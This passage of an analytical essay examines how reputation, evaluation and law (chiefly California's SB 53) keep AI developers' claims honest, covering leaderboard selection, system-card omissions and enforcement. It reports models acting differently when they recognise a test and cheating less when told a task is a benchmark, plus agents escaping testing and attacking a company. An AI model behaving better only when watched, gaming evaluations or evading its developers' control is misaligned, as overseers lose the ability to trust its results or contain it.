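The legal penalties took much longer. In February 2013 the US Justice Department sued S&P, alleging it had falsely told investors that its ratings were objective and independent. On 3 February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. On 13 January 2017 Moody's agreed to pay almost $864 million in a similar settlement. Neither company admitted breaking the law, and both are still major rating agencies.

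Those payments came about eight and ten years after an inflated rating issued in early 2007. When issuing the rating, a company that discounts future money at 10% a year would have counted each dollar of the first payment as 47 cents and each dollar of the second as 39 cents, even if it had been certain it would have to pay. The rating agencies also never lost all their future income, which is the punishment the calculation above assumes.

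### Honesty in a laboratory

In both markets, many false claims went unnoticed or came to light years later. In *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, Wilson and Vespa (2020) describe an experiment in which receivers learned the truth after every report, yet most senders still lied.

In each round, a computer picked Left or Right with equal probability. The sender saw the result and recommended one of the two, and the receiver then chose Left, Middle or Right. The sender earned $3 if the receiver chose Left, $1 for Middle and nothing for Right, whatever the computer had picked. The receiver earned $3 for matching the computer, nothing for choosing the opposite side and $2 for Middle either way. Left was therefore the good state, and the sender always wanted the receiver to believe the computer had picked it.

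After each round, the pair had a 75% chance of playing another. The table shows the share of senders who honestly reported Right in the last eight of each person's twenty games. The figures come from Wilson and Vespa's online appendix.

| Arrangement | First round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A new partner every round | 19% | 17% |
| The same partner throughout | 40% | 26% |
| Same partner, who also sees what the sender would have reported in the other state | 46% | 32% |
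| Same partner, who can pay the sender | 69% | 57% |
| Same partner, after a free chat | 81% | 80% |

A continuing relationship made little difference by itself, and the gap between 17% and 26% was not statistically significant. Letting receivers see the sender's whole reporting policy after each round didn't help much either. Receivers mostly ignored the recommendations and chose Middle.

The payoffs explain much of this. Without useful information, the receiver chooses Middle and the sender earns $1 a round. If the sender is honest and the receiver follows every recommendation, the sender earns $3 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $1.50. A lie about Right gains the sender $3 immediately. If the receiver then stops listening, the sender earns 50 cents less a round over an expected three further rounds, a loss of $1.50. The sender therefore earns more by lying, even though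 the receiver is certain to discover the lie.

If the receiver responds to an honest "Right" by choosing Middle, the sender earns $1 for bad news and $2 a round on average. A lie then gains the sender only $2 and costs an expected $3, so the sender earns more by being honest. The receiver earns $2.50 a round, less than the $3 it could make by using the information fully but more than the $2 it makes with no information. Wilson and Vespa call the sender's extra income an information rent.

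Few pairs found this arrangement without talking. Once they could chat before a game, about three-quarters of the conversations mentioned it. One receiver offered, "I'll click middle when it's right if you tell the truth." Only about 7% of the conversations that mentioned the arrangement also mentioned a punishment for breaking it.

Pairs that discussed the rent were about 50 percentage points more likely to get the best joint result in every good round, while discussing other strategies had no clear effect. This suggests that friendliness alone doesn't explain why chatting made people more honest, but the pairs chose their own topics, so the comparison isn't conclusive. The arrangement in which receivers could pay senders is better evidence, because it more than doubled honest reporting without any conversation. The experiment was small, with 14 or 16 people per session and three sessions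 per arrangement, and the stakes were a few dollars.

### An AI developer's position

An AI developer is like a card seller when it praises its own product and like a rating agency when it reports on a danger that may take years to appear. It can't escape a bad record by opening a new account, so it has more reason to protect its reputation than an eBay fraudster does. But a developer that sells little besides AI models earns most of its income from the products whose dangers it reports on, and in Mathis and colleagues' model reputation fails to keep reports honest under that condition. Google also has advertising income to lose if its reputation suffers. Outside testers can check a model as a grader checks a card, but the developer can keep changing the model after the test, whereas a graded card stays the same in its sealed case. The developer's incentive to be honest also depends on how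 others respond to bad news. If a regulator blocks every model that a developer admits is dangerous, the developer has as little to gain from admitting it as the sender who earned nothing for honestly reporting "Right".

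## Private tests and selective publication: the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta advertised a Chatbot Arena score that belonged to a different model from the one it released. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, which began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, turns the votes into scores that work like chess ratings. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests.

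### What Meta submitted

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. In its announcement, Meta cited a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, which put the company in second place. Its best earlier model had scored 1268. Meta said that the score came from an experimental chat version, and added in small print that it had optimised this version for conversation. It did not release the experimental version. People who read that version's answers on the Arena found them long, chatty and full of emojis.

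LMArena responded within days by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's contests. It said that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy did not match what it expected from developers, and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which entered the ranking in 32nd place, well over a hundred points below the experimental one. It promised to update its policies so that evaluations would be fair and reproducible.

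Outsiders caught the discrepancy almost at once, because they could download Maverick and compare its answers with those on the Arena. But LMArena kept ranking Meta's models. In the platform model's terms, $q$ was close to 1, but Meta lost little of its standing on the Arena by being caught.

Meta did suffer damage elsewhere. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different versions of the model for different benchmarks. He said Mark Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. Llama 4 had also disappointed many of its users, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from the leaderboard affair.

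### Twenty-seven variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers tested models privately before publishing a score. LMArena let developers test unreleased models under code names. A developer could see the scores of all its variants, publish the best and withdraw the rest. The paper draws on about two million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. To identify the developers of the code-named models, Singh and colleagues sent the models prompts asking who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4.

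To measure how much luck affected scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, where several of them worked. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, which gives it a reason to complain about the rules, but anyone could repeat this test.

Singh and colleagues also found that some developers received far more Arena data than others. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while about 30% had gone to 83 models with downloadable weights combined. When they increased the Arena's share of a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

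LMArena disputed much of this, replying that it had described its private testing publicly since March 2024 and that letting one developer submit more models did not treat another unfairly. ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so a gain there may not carry over to human votes. LMArena also defended the selection itself, arguing that users benefit when a developer tests several variants and releases the one people like best. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to stop developers from withdrawing scores and to cap the number of private variants, perhaps at three. LMArena saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public could not try, but said it would mark a model's score as provisional until new votes came in if the developer had tested many variants at once.

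### How much luck can add

LMArena's defence works if the variants really differ in quality. Suppose instead that all 27 are equally good, and that each measured score is the true score plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that every one of them scores less than $x$ standard deviations above the truth is

$$\Phi(x)^{27}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a single one does, under the normal distribution. This reaches one half at $x = 1.95$, so the best of the 27 is as likely as not to score at least that far above its true level. Its average is 2.0 standard deviations above. The developer need not tell a single lie. All 27 scores are honest measurements, and so is the one it publishes, but a reader who takes that score for the result of a single test will overrate the model.

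On the Arena, $\sigma$ for evenly matched models is roughly 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about 6 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 27 equally good variants would then gain about 13 points by luck. That could move a model several places in a crowded part of the ranking, but it explains very little of the gap between the two Mavericks. Most of that gap must have come from tuning the experimental version to voters' tastes.

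New votes after release would remove the effect of luck, because the winning variant's luck in the earlier votes would not carry over. The effect of tuning would remain, and the remedy for that is to require the developer to release the model it tested.

A reader who knew the number of variants could also correct for luck, which raises the best score by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three variants, 1.54 with ten and 2.0 with 27. Without that number, any single correction will be wrong for some developers. Subtracting one standard deviation from every score, for example, would leave a developer that ran 27 tests overrated and penalise one that ran a single test, giving the latter a reason to run more.

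### Secret tests can hurt the developer

Two groups of economists have studied a sender in this position, which can hide test results but can't forge them. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) model a sender that starts with a public test, whose result everyone sees. The sender then privately learns how many more tests it can run, runs as many of them as it likes, and publishes whichever results it chooses. They ask whether the sender can still earn its commitment payoff, which is what it would earn if it could commit to running only the public test.

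In their main example, the receiver has three actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. The receiver could be a regulator and the sender a developer, with the actions being to refuse a model, allow a limited release or allow a full release. The regulator refuses the model if the chance that it is safe is below 1/3, allows a limited release if the chance is between 1/3 and 2/3, and allows a full release if it is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the regulator is assumed to choose the action the developer prefers.

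In an example with 2,000 models, 600 are safe. A developer that can commit to a public test designs one that all 600 safe models and 1,200 of the unsafe ones pass. A model that passes then has a one-in-three chance of being safe, which is just enough for a limited release. The developer earns an average of 1.8 per model, compared with 0.9 if it revealed the truth about every model.

Now suppose that in half of all cases, the developer can also run one secret test. After a pass, it could use that test to find out whether the model is safe, and publish the result only if it is. Its safe models would then get a full release, and its unsafe ones would keep their limited release as long as the regulator suspected nothing.

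But the regulator suspects that the developer may behave this way. If the developer does, 300 safe models and 1,200 unsafe ones pass the public test and come with no further result. Such a model has a one in five chance of being safe, so the regulator refuses it. The developer therefore loses the limited release even for safe models on which it had no secret test to run.

Dai and colleagues prove that in this case no equilibrium gives the developer its commitment payoff. Their argument also lets us work out the most it can earn, which they don't calculate:

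- The developer starts with a stricter public test, which the 600 safe models and only 750 of the unsafe ones pass.
- For half of the models that passed, it can run a secret test. It designs this test so that all 300 safe models in that half pass, along with 150 of the 375 unsafe ones, and it publishes only the passes.
- The regulator gives these 450 models a full release, because two-thirds of them are safe. It gives the other 900 models that passed the public test a limited release, because one-third of them are safe.

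The average is now 1.575 instead of 1.8, so the developer would be better off if it could prove that it had no secret tests. The regulator benefits from being suspicious. Under commitment, the developer's reports had no value to the regulator, as in the simpler case of approval or refusal. Now 450 models come with evidence strong enough to be useful, and 750 unsafe models get some kind of release instead of 1,200.

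### When hidden results matter

Whether hidden results matter depends on whether the sender could gain by proving more. Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the sender would gain nothing by proving any possibility the receiver has not ruled out. In the example, the belief that there is a one-in-three chance of safety is not credible, because proving safety would turn a limited release into a full one. The sender here always wants a higher action, and better news always leads to one. Dai and colleagues show that in such settings, the sender is guaranteed the commitment payoff, whatever the receiver suspects about hidden tests, only if every belief the best public test can produce is credible.

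The earlier regulator that either approves or refuses a model meets this condition. Once the regulator has approved a model, the developer has nothing more to gain by proving it safe, so it can still earn its commitment payoff however many secret tests the regulator suspects. On a leaderboard, a developer can nearly always gain by ranking higher, so suspicion of secret tests should do more damage there.

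The damage also depends on how unsure the receiver is about the number of tests a developer can run. If everyone knows that a developer can run exactly three more tests, it can run three that reveal nothing and publish all three results, which proves that it has hidden none. If the receiver is almost certain of the number, some equilibrium still gives the developer close to its commitment payoff. But if many different numbers are reasonably likely, the payoff can fall well short of that. A developer with one more test than another can always copy the other's behaviour and use the spare test to look for good news. In an equilibrium close to the commitment payoff, each additional test would raise the developer's payoff by some minimum amount. With enough possible numbers of tests, the payoff would exceed the most that any developer could get, so such an equilibrium can't exist.

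If the receiver puts no upper limit on the number of hidden tests, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. The receiver assumes the worst about whatever the evidence leaves open, because the sender might always have run one more test and hidden the result. The sender's best response is to run a public test that leaves nothing open.

Publishing the number of private variants each developer tests, as well as limiting it, would therefore help honest developers on the Arena. A developer that had tested only one model could show that it had not picked the best score from several.

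### How scepticism can restore the developer's payoff

Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, remove the public test as well. The sender runs all its tests in private and publishes any results it likes, and the receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender could run. They still find an equilibrium in which the sender earns its full commitment payoff, provided that the sender can always run at least one test and that the receiver has a response bad enough for the sender to deter it from publishing anything unexpected.

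In their example, half of all products are good, and a buyer needs to be 75% sure before buying. With commitment, the seller would use a test that every good product and a third of the bad ones pass. It can't use that test in private, because a seller with 27 attempts would almost certainly get a pass for any bad product. It therefore uses a stricter test, runs it as often as it can and publishes a pass if it gets one. The table shows how strict the test must be when the number of attempts is random with a known average (a geometric distribution).

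| Average number of tests | Chance that a bad product passes a single test | What a pass would mean if it were the only test | What the buyer concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 75% sure | 75% sure |
| 2 | 20% | 83% sure | 75% sure |
| 10 | 4.8% | 95% sure | 75% sure |
| 27 | 1.8% | 98% sure | 75% sure |

In every row, a third of the bad products have a pass to show. Taken at face value, a pass on the strictest test would be near-proof of quality, but the buyer knows how the seller obtained it and discounts it until it only just justifies a purchase. The seller makes as many sales as it would with commitment. The buyer gains nothing on average, because one purchase in four is a bad product and the loss from a bad product is three times the gain from a good one. Scepticism therefore stops the buyer from being fooled but does not make the seller more honest.

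If there is any chance that the seller could not run a test, it can no longer earn the full commitment payoff in this example. Some good products would then have no results to show. The buyer has to refuse products without results, because otherwise sellers of bad products would report nothing. The seller therefore loses the sales of good products it could not test.

### What separates the two results

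The two papers seem to contradict each other on whether hidden tests leave the sender worse off. Their results differ because they make different assumptions about how a receiver treats unexpected evidence, not because Dai and colleagues' model starts with a public test.

In Arieli and Stewart's main result, the receiver may draw any conclusion from a surprising disclosure. For example, if the regulator with three options expects a routine test result and the developer instead publishes conclusive proof that its model is safe, the regulator may treat this as a sign of danger and refuse the model. A developer that expects this reaction has no reason to look for the proof. Dai and colleagues require the regulator to accept conclusive proof even when it is unexpected. The developer then always has a use for a spare test, and the persuasion scheme fails.

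Arieli and Stewart need an extra condition for their result when they add a similar requirement, that a receiver can't believe something the evidence has ruled out. If the sender cares only about what the receiver does, this condition is the same as Dai and colleagues' credibility. The papers therefore agree that the sender can keep its commitment payoff in yes-or-no decisions, but they reach different conclusions about graded decisions like the regulator's.

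For claims about what a model can do, Dai and colleagues' assumption seems more realistic. A customer who watches a model solve a hard programming problem won't conclude that it can't program. But tests can't prove that a model is safe, because no set of tests rules out every danger. Arieli and Stewart point out that their added requirement makes no difference if every test leaves at least a small chance of each possibility. A developer that selects among its danger tests may therefore keep more of its persuasive power than one that selects among its coding scores.

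### What a safety report leaves out

In both models, the receiver at least knows what question the tests are supposed to answer. A system card covers hundreds of questions, and a reader may not notice if one is missing.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (12 November 2026), the pseudonymous writer cheema criticised the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on these grounds. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic had looked for signs of it inside the model during automated behaviour tests. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice it made. The figure was 32% to 36% for three recent Claude models.

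The critique accepts that Anthropic made a serious effort to measure how often this happened, but calls the wording confusing and the results incomplete. Its more important complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect this awareness had on the model's behaviour. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it notices a test, its good results overstate how well it will behave in ordinary use, and a reader who knows the 43% but not the size of the effect can't tell how much to discount them.

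An outsider had published an estimate of this kind the day before. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, which was released alongside Mythos 5.2, on a task that offered an easy way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence reduced the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The study took a couple of days and used a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, it suggests that the missing effect can be large and that a developer could measure it, at least roughly.

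None of this shows that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. It may never have made the measurement, and a strategic developer would probably not have published the 43%. As with the seller that could not run a test, silence can have an innocent explanation. A reader who always assumes the worst will therefore be unfair to some honest developers, while one who doesn't will let others hide things. A law against false statements doesn't solve this, because an omission breaks no rule unless there is a separate duty to report.

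### The hidden filter on Claude Fable 5

A developer can also disclose a measure in its report that outsiders cannot observe in use. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. One paragraph, which Willison (2026) quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, described new measures that limited the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as work on the infrastructure for training them. Anthropic said it introduced the measures because recent models could speed up their own development.

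Fable 5 openly passed users with risky cybersecurity and biology requests on to a weaker model. Under the new limits, however, a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer and have no way of knowing it, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

The share of traffic was tiny, but it included the requests that matter most to anyone checking how well Fable 5 could do AI research. An outside tester who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model or the filter was the cause. The public version of Llama 4 was weaker than the model behind its advertised score. Outsiders testing Fable 5 could have measured a weaker model than Anthropic had, on an ability Anthropic considered dangerous enough to restrict.

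Researchers and developers began complaining within hours, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. This criticism is the kind of reputational penalty the formal models describe, because it makes people less willing to believe the developer's next warning.

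Anthropic backed down a day after the release, apologising and telling Goldman that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement that flagged requests would visibly fall back to the older model Opus 4.8 from that week on. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, whereas the company could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner. On 11 June Anthropic also noted in the system card's change log that an earlier version of the card had described the original safeguards.

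Anthropic's reputation suffered quickly here, but over a filter that critics had learned about from its own system card. If Anthropic had not disclosed the filter there, they would have had to infer it from weak answers to about three in every ten thousand requests.

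## California's law against false statements about catastrophic risk

Since 1 January 2026, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has allowed California to fine large AI developers for false statements on a narrow set of subjects. The Act resembles the platform that demands the truth on only some signals. The main difference is that developers who break the Act are fined but keep their place in the market.

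### Which statements fall under the Act

The text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Act forbids two kinds of statement:

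- Materially false or misleading statements by any frontier developer about the catastrophic risks of its models, or about how it manages those risks.
- Materially false or misleading statements by a large frontier developer about whether it has implemented or complied with its frontier AI framework. This is the Act's name for the safety framework on catastrophic risks that every large developer must publish.

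Both rules apply beyond system cards, so a false claim in an interview could break either one. The first rule covers exaggeration as well as understatement, so a developer that materially exaggerated a catastrophic danger to advertise its model would break it.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

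1. give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information already available elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

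The Act exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An honest technical mistake like OpenAI's misconfigured health tests would probably qualify if it concerned a catastrophic risk, but a sincere claim without good grounds would not. One argument for the exception is that false accusations did more damage than missed lies in the platform model. But the exception also makes lies harder to punish, because a court has to consider what the developer believed and why, as well as whether the statement was true.

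Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the Act but faces no fine under it.

### Claims the Act leaves out

The table applies these definitions to some claims that a large developer might make. The answers are interpretations of the law's text, since no court ruling is available.

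| Claim, supposing it is false | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| "This model can't help anyone make a nerve agent." | Yes |
| "This model can't carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack on its own." | Yes |
| "We ran every test that our framework requires." | Yes |
| "This model gives little help to a hacker who directs each step." | Probably not |
| "This model can't help anyone build a conventional bomb." | Probably not |
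| "This model scores 90% on a programming test." | No |
| "This chatbot is safe for teenagers." | No |

If two developers understated equally destructive hacking abilities, but only one developer's model could use them without human supervision, the Act would cover only that developer's report. The Act doesn't cover the programming score because the score isn't about catastrophe. Meta's advertised score for an unreleased version of Llama 4 would have been outside the Act for the same reason. Other laws against deceptive business practices may still apply to such claims.

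A developer can widen or narrow the Act's coverage by what it puts in its framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers harmful manipulation, which is not one of the three dangers in the Act. If OpenAI falsely claimed to have followed that part of its framework, the claim might still count as a false statement about compliance. If a developer's framework contained fewer commitments, the Act would cover fewer of the false statements it could make.

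The Act addresses some omissions by requiring disclosure. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it conducted under its framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies the redactions, and it must keep the unredacted text for five years. The developer therefore can't lawfully leave out a bad result from a test conducted under its framework. It could probably withhold the result of an extra test outside the framework, unless the omission made another of its statements misleading.

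A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, warns that companies may find it safest to say nothing about catastrophic risk in interviews and posts, since any statement could turn out to be "materially false or misleading". The law's disclosure duties prevent complete silence, and its good-faith exception makes frank speech less risky. But executives have no duty to talk about catastrophic risk, and a cautious lawyer might well tell them not to.

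### What a $1 million fine can deter

Let $G$ be what a developer gains from a lie, $F$ the fine, and $q$ the probability that it ends up paying. If the fine is the only penalty, it deters the lie only when

$$qF > G$$

With $F$ at the $1 million ceiling, the fine deters lies worth less than $500,000 if $q = 0.5$, $100,000 if $q = 0.1$, and $10,000 if $q = 0.01$.

Even a $q$ of 0.5 is too high, because someone has to find the evidence, the Attorney General has to sue, and a court has to agree that the statement was materially false and that the exception doesn't apply. If each of these three steps has an even chance, $q$ is 0.125 and the fine deters only lies worth less than $125,000.

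Suppose that a new model would earn $10 million in profit a day, and that an honest report would delay its release by a week. If the developer never makes up the lost week, a lie is worth $70 million. The expected fine at $q = 0.5$ would equal 72 minutes of profit. Perfect detection would raise it to the $1 million maximum, or 2.4 hours of profit, so detecting more lies can't solve the problem unless the maximum rises. That maximum is less than 0.2% of the previous year's revenue for any developer that can be fined.

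But the ceiling applies to each violation, and one deception could involve several. A developer might repeat a false claim in its system card and in interviews, and also commit a separate violation by breaking its framework. The Act doesn't explain how to count repeated statements. To deter the $70 million lie at $q = 0.5$, the state would need to fine 140 violations at the maximum.

### Europe and New York

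Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. At $q = 0.5$, that maximum fine would deter lies worth up to €300 million, and even at $q = 0.01$ it would deter those worth up to €6 million.

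But the European rule covers different statements. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. It can also fine breaches of the AI Act's other duties, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. A false claim to customers or journalists isn't in itself punishable under this rule, but it could be in California if it concerned catastrophic risk. The European rule covers more subjects, though, and the Commission can also use it to punish omissions from a provider's answer.

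The Commission also has more ways to investigate. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), a panel of 60 independent experts has been in place since June. If a model presents a concrete risk across the EU, the panel can issue an alert that activates the Commission's investigative powers, and a third of the panel's members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider.

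New York's RAISE Act is much closer to California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that the state's attorney general could sue large developers for false statements or missing reports, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature amended the act in 2026 to follow SB 53 closely, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. At $q = 0.5$, the maximum fine for repeat offenders deters lies worth less than $1.5 million. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with such a law. One false system card could therefore lead to fines in several states, but their total would still be small compared with the value of a major launch.

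### Publicity and lost access

A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would lose as much as the maximum fine if its revenue fell by 0.005%. Publicity could therefore easily hurt it more than the fine. But it may not, because the likely victims of a catastrophe are mostly not customers. Someone who buys a coding assistant wants it to write good code, and may keep using it even after learning that its maker misreported the safeguards against a rogue model. Customers have a stronger reason to react to an inflated coding score, which the Act doesn't cover.

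A court's finding that a developer had lied might be more persuasive than an accusation. Governments, insurers and investors could stop relying on that developer's reports because of it, and the lawsuit would then matter mainly for the evidence it gave them. A settlement without an admission, like those of S&P and Moody's, would be less useful to them.

A ban on sales would be a far heavier penalty, costing the same developer about $55 million in revenue for a single day. SB 53 provides only for a fine and does not authorize the state to withdraw a model. But the state has other laws, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026 over AI agents that escaped from testing, cites unfair-competition and nuisance law in its caption.

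### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

About five weeks after the Act took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had released in early February 2026.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework called for special safeguards for such models in case they deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid what they could do. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

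OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had said the same in the safety report it released with the model. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, so it saw no need for the safeguards.

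OpenAI based that belief on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out such autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him.

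The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No ruling or fine appears to have become public since. Outsiders can infer little from this about whether OpenAI broke the Act, because the office may have investigated and found nothing, may still be investigating, or may never have started.

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI again. In May, OpenAI had published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which committed it to assess each new model in four risk categories and assign a tier from one to three in each. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the system cards for three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counted at least three violations. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied,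 and described the new framework as an explanation of how its existing practices align with legal requirements.

This second complaint leaves less room for argument about wording, because anyone can check whether a card contains a tier. OpenAI could still have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the argument would be about whether the summaries that the Act requires must include them. OpenAI would probably have published the tiers to be safe if the February publicity had seriously hurt it.

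### How vague wording protects a developer

In the February dispute, both sides agreed on the model's cybersecurity rating, but OpenAI argued that the safeguards weren't required. The Midas Project had found the conduct it objected to but couldn't establish that it was a violation. Let $a$ be the probability that a court reads the framework strictly enough to find a violation. The expected fine then falls from $qF$ to $qaF$. Even if outsiders were certain to discover the facts ($q = 1$), a 30% chance of a strict reading would reduce the expected fine from $1 million to $300,000.

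OpenAI's reading also makes it harder to check whether safeguards are required. If a high cybersecurity rating is enough, anyone can tell from the published rating, but if the model must also have long-range autonomy, outsiders need to judge an ability that OpenAI itself can measure only by proxy. Ambiguity can therefore lower both $a$ and $q$.

A vague rule also weakens commitment, because the developer can wait until it knows how dangerous a model is and then choose the reading that allows the release. This can happen even if nobody planned it when drafting the framework, because companies write frameworks for models that don't exist yet and some unintended gaps are inevitable.

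The good-faith exception protects statements, so it could cover OpenAI's claim to be confident in its compliance. It doesn't cover the separate offence of a developer's failure to comply with its own framework. If a court adopted the strict reading, OpenAI's sincerity would not excuse the missing safeguards, although the court might set a lower fine.

Courts could discourage vague promises by interpreting them against the company that wrote them, as they often do with contracts. The Act also requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when it weakens a promise. But a developer may avoid this rule by clarifying a promise in a system card and maintaining that the framework always meant the same thing.

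### Who would find a false statement

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the Act for having no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits. A California Assembly committee delayed that requirement until 2030 to give enough auditors time to enter the field, and amendments later removed it, according to a California Legislature analysis.

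In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the Act's general approach. They argue that because AI changes so fast, detailed rules could lock in bad policy, while waiting to regulate could leave the public exposed. The Act instead lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives the government a basis for checking it. They regard the Act as a first step and think California must strengthen outside assessment and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

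The two Midas Project complaints give this defence some support. An outside group with no access to OpenAI's systems could compare a published framework with published system cards and point to apparent gaps. This method can't detect an invented test result, because the system card would still be consistent with the framework.

The state depends mainly on insiders to detect false statements. The Act bars developers from punishing covered employees for reporting to the Attorney General or a federal authority, or using contracts to stop them. This protection applies when employees have reasonable cause to report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also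 provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

Small changes in employees' willingness to report could matter a great deal. If ten people know that a statement is false and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 18%. If protection raises each person's chance to 4%, the chance of at least one report rises to 34%. The real effect could be larger or smaller because colleagues influence one another. A developer can also reduce the effect by letting fewer people know that the statement is false.

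*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for the Act's special protections. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a false claim while doing other work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which the Act leaves in force for reports of violations. The special protections also don't cover an employee who goes to a journalist.

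Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Officials could compare these summaries with the developer's public statements. Incident reports are less helpful because the law defines a reportable incident narrowly. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said even the July attack by OpenAI's agents on another company fell below the threshold. OpenAI then asked for a stronger law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

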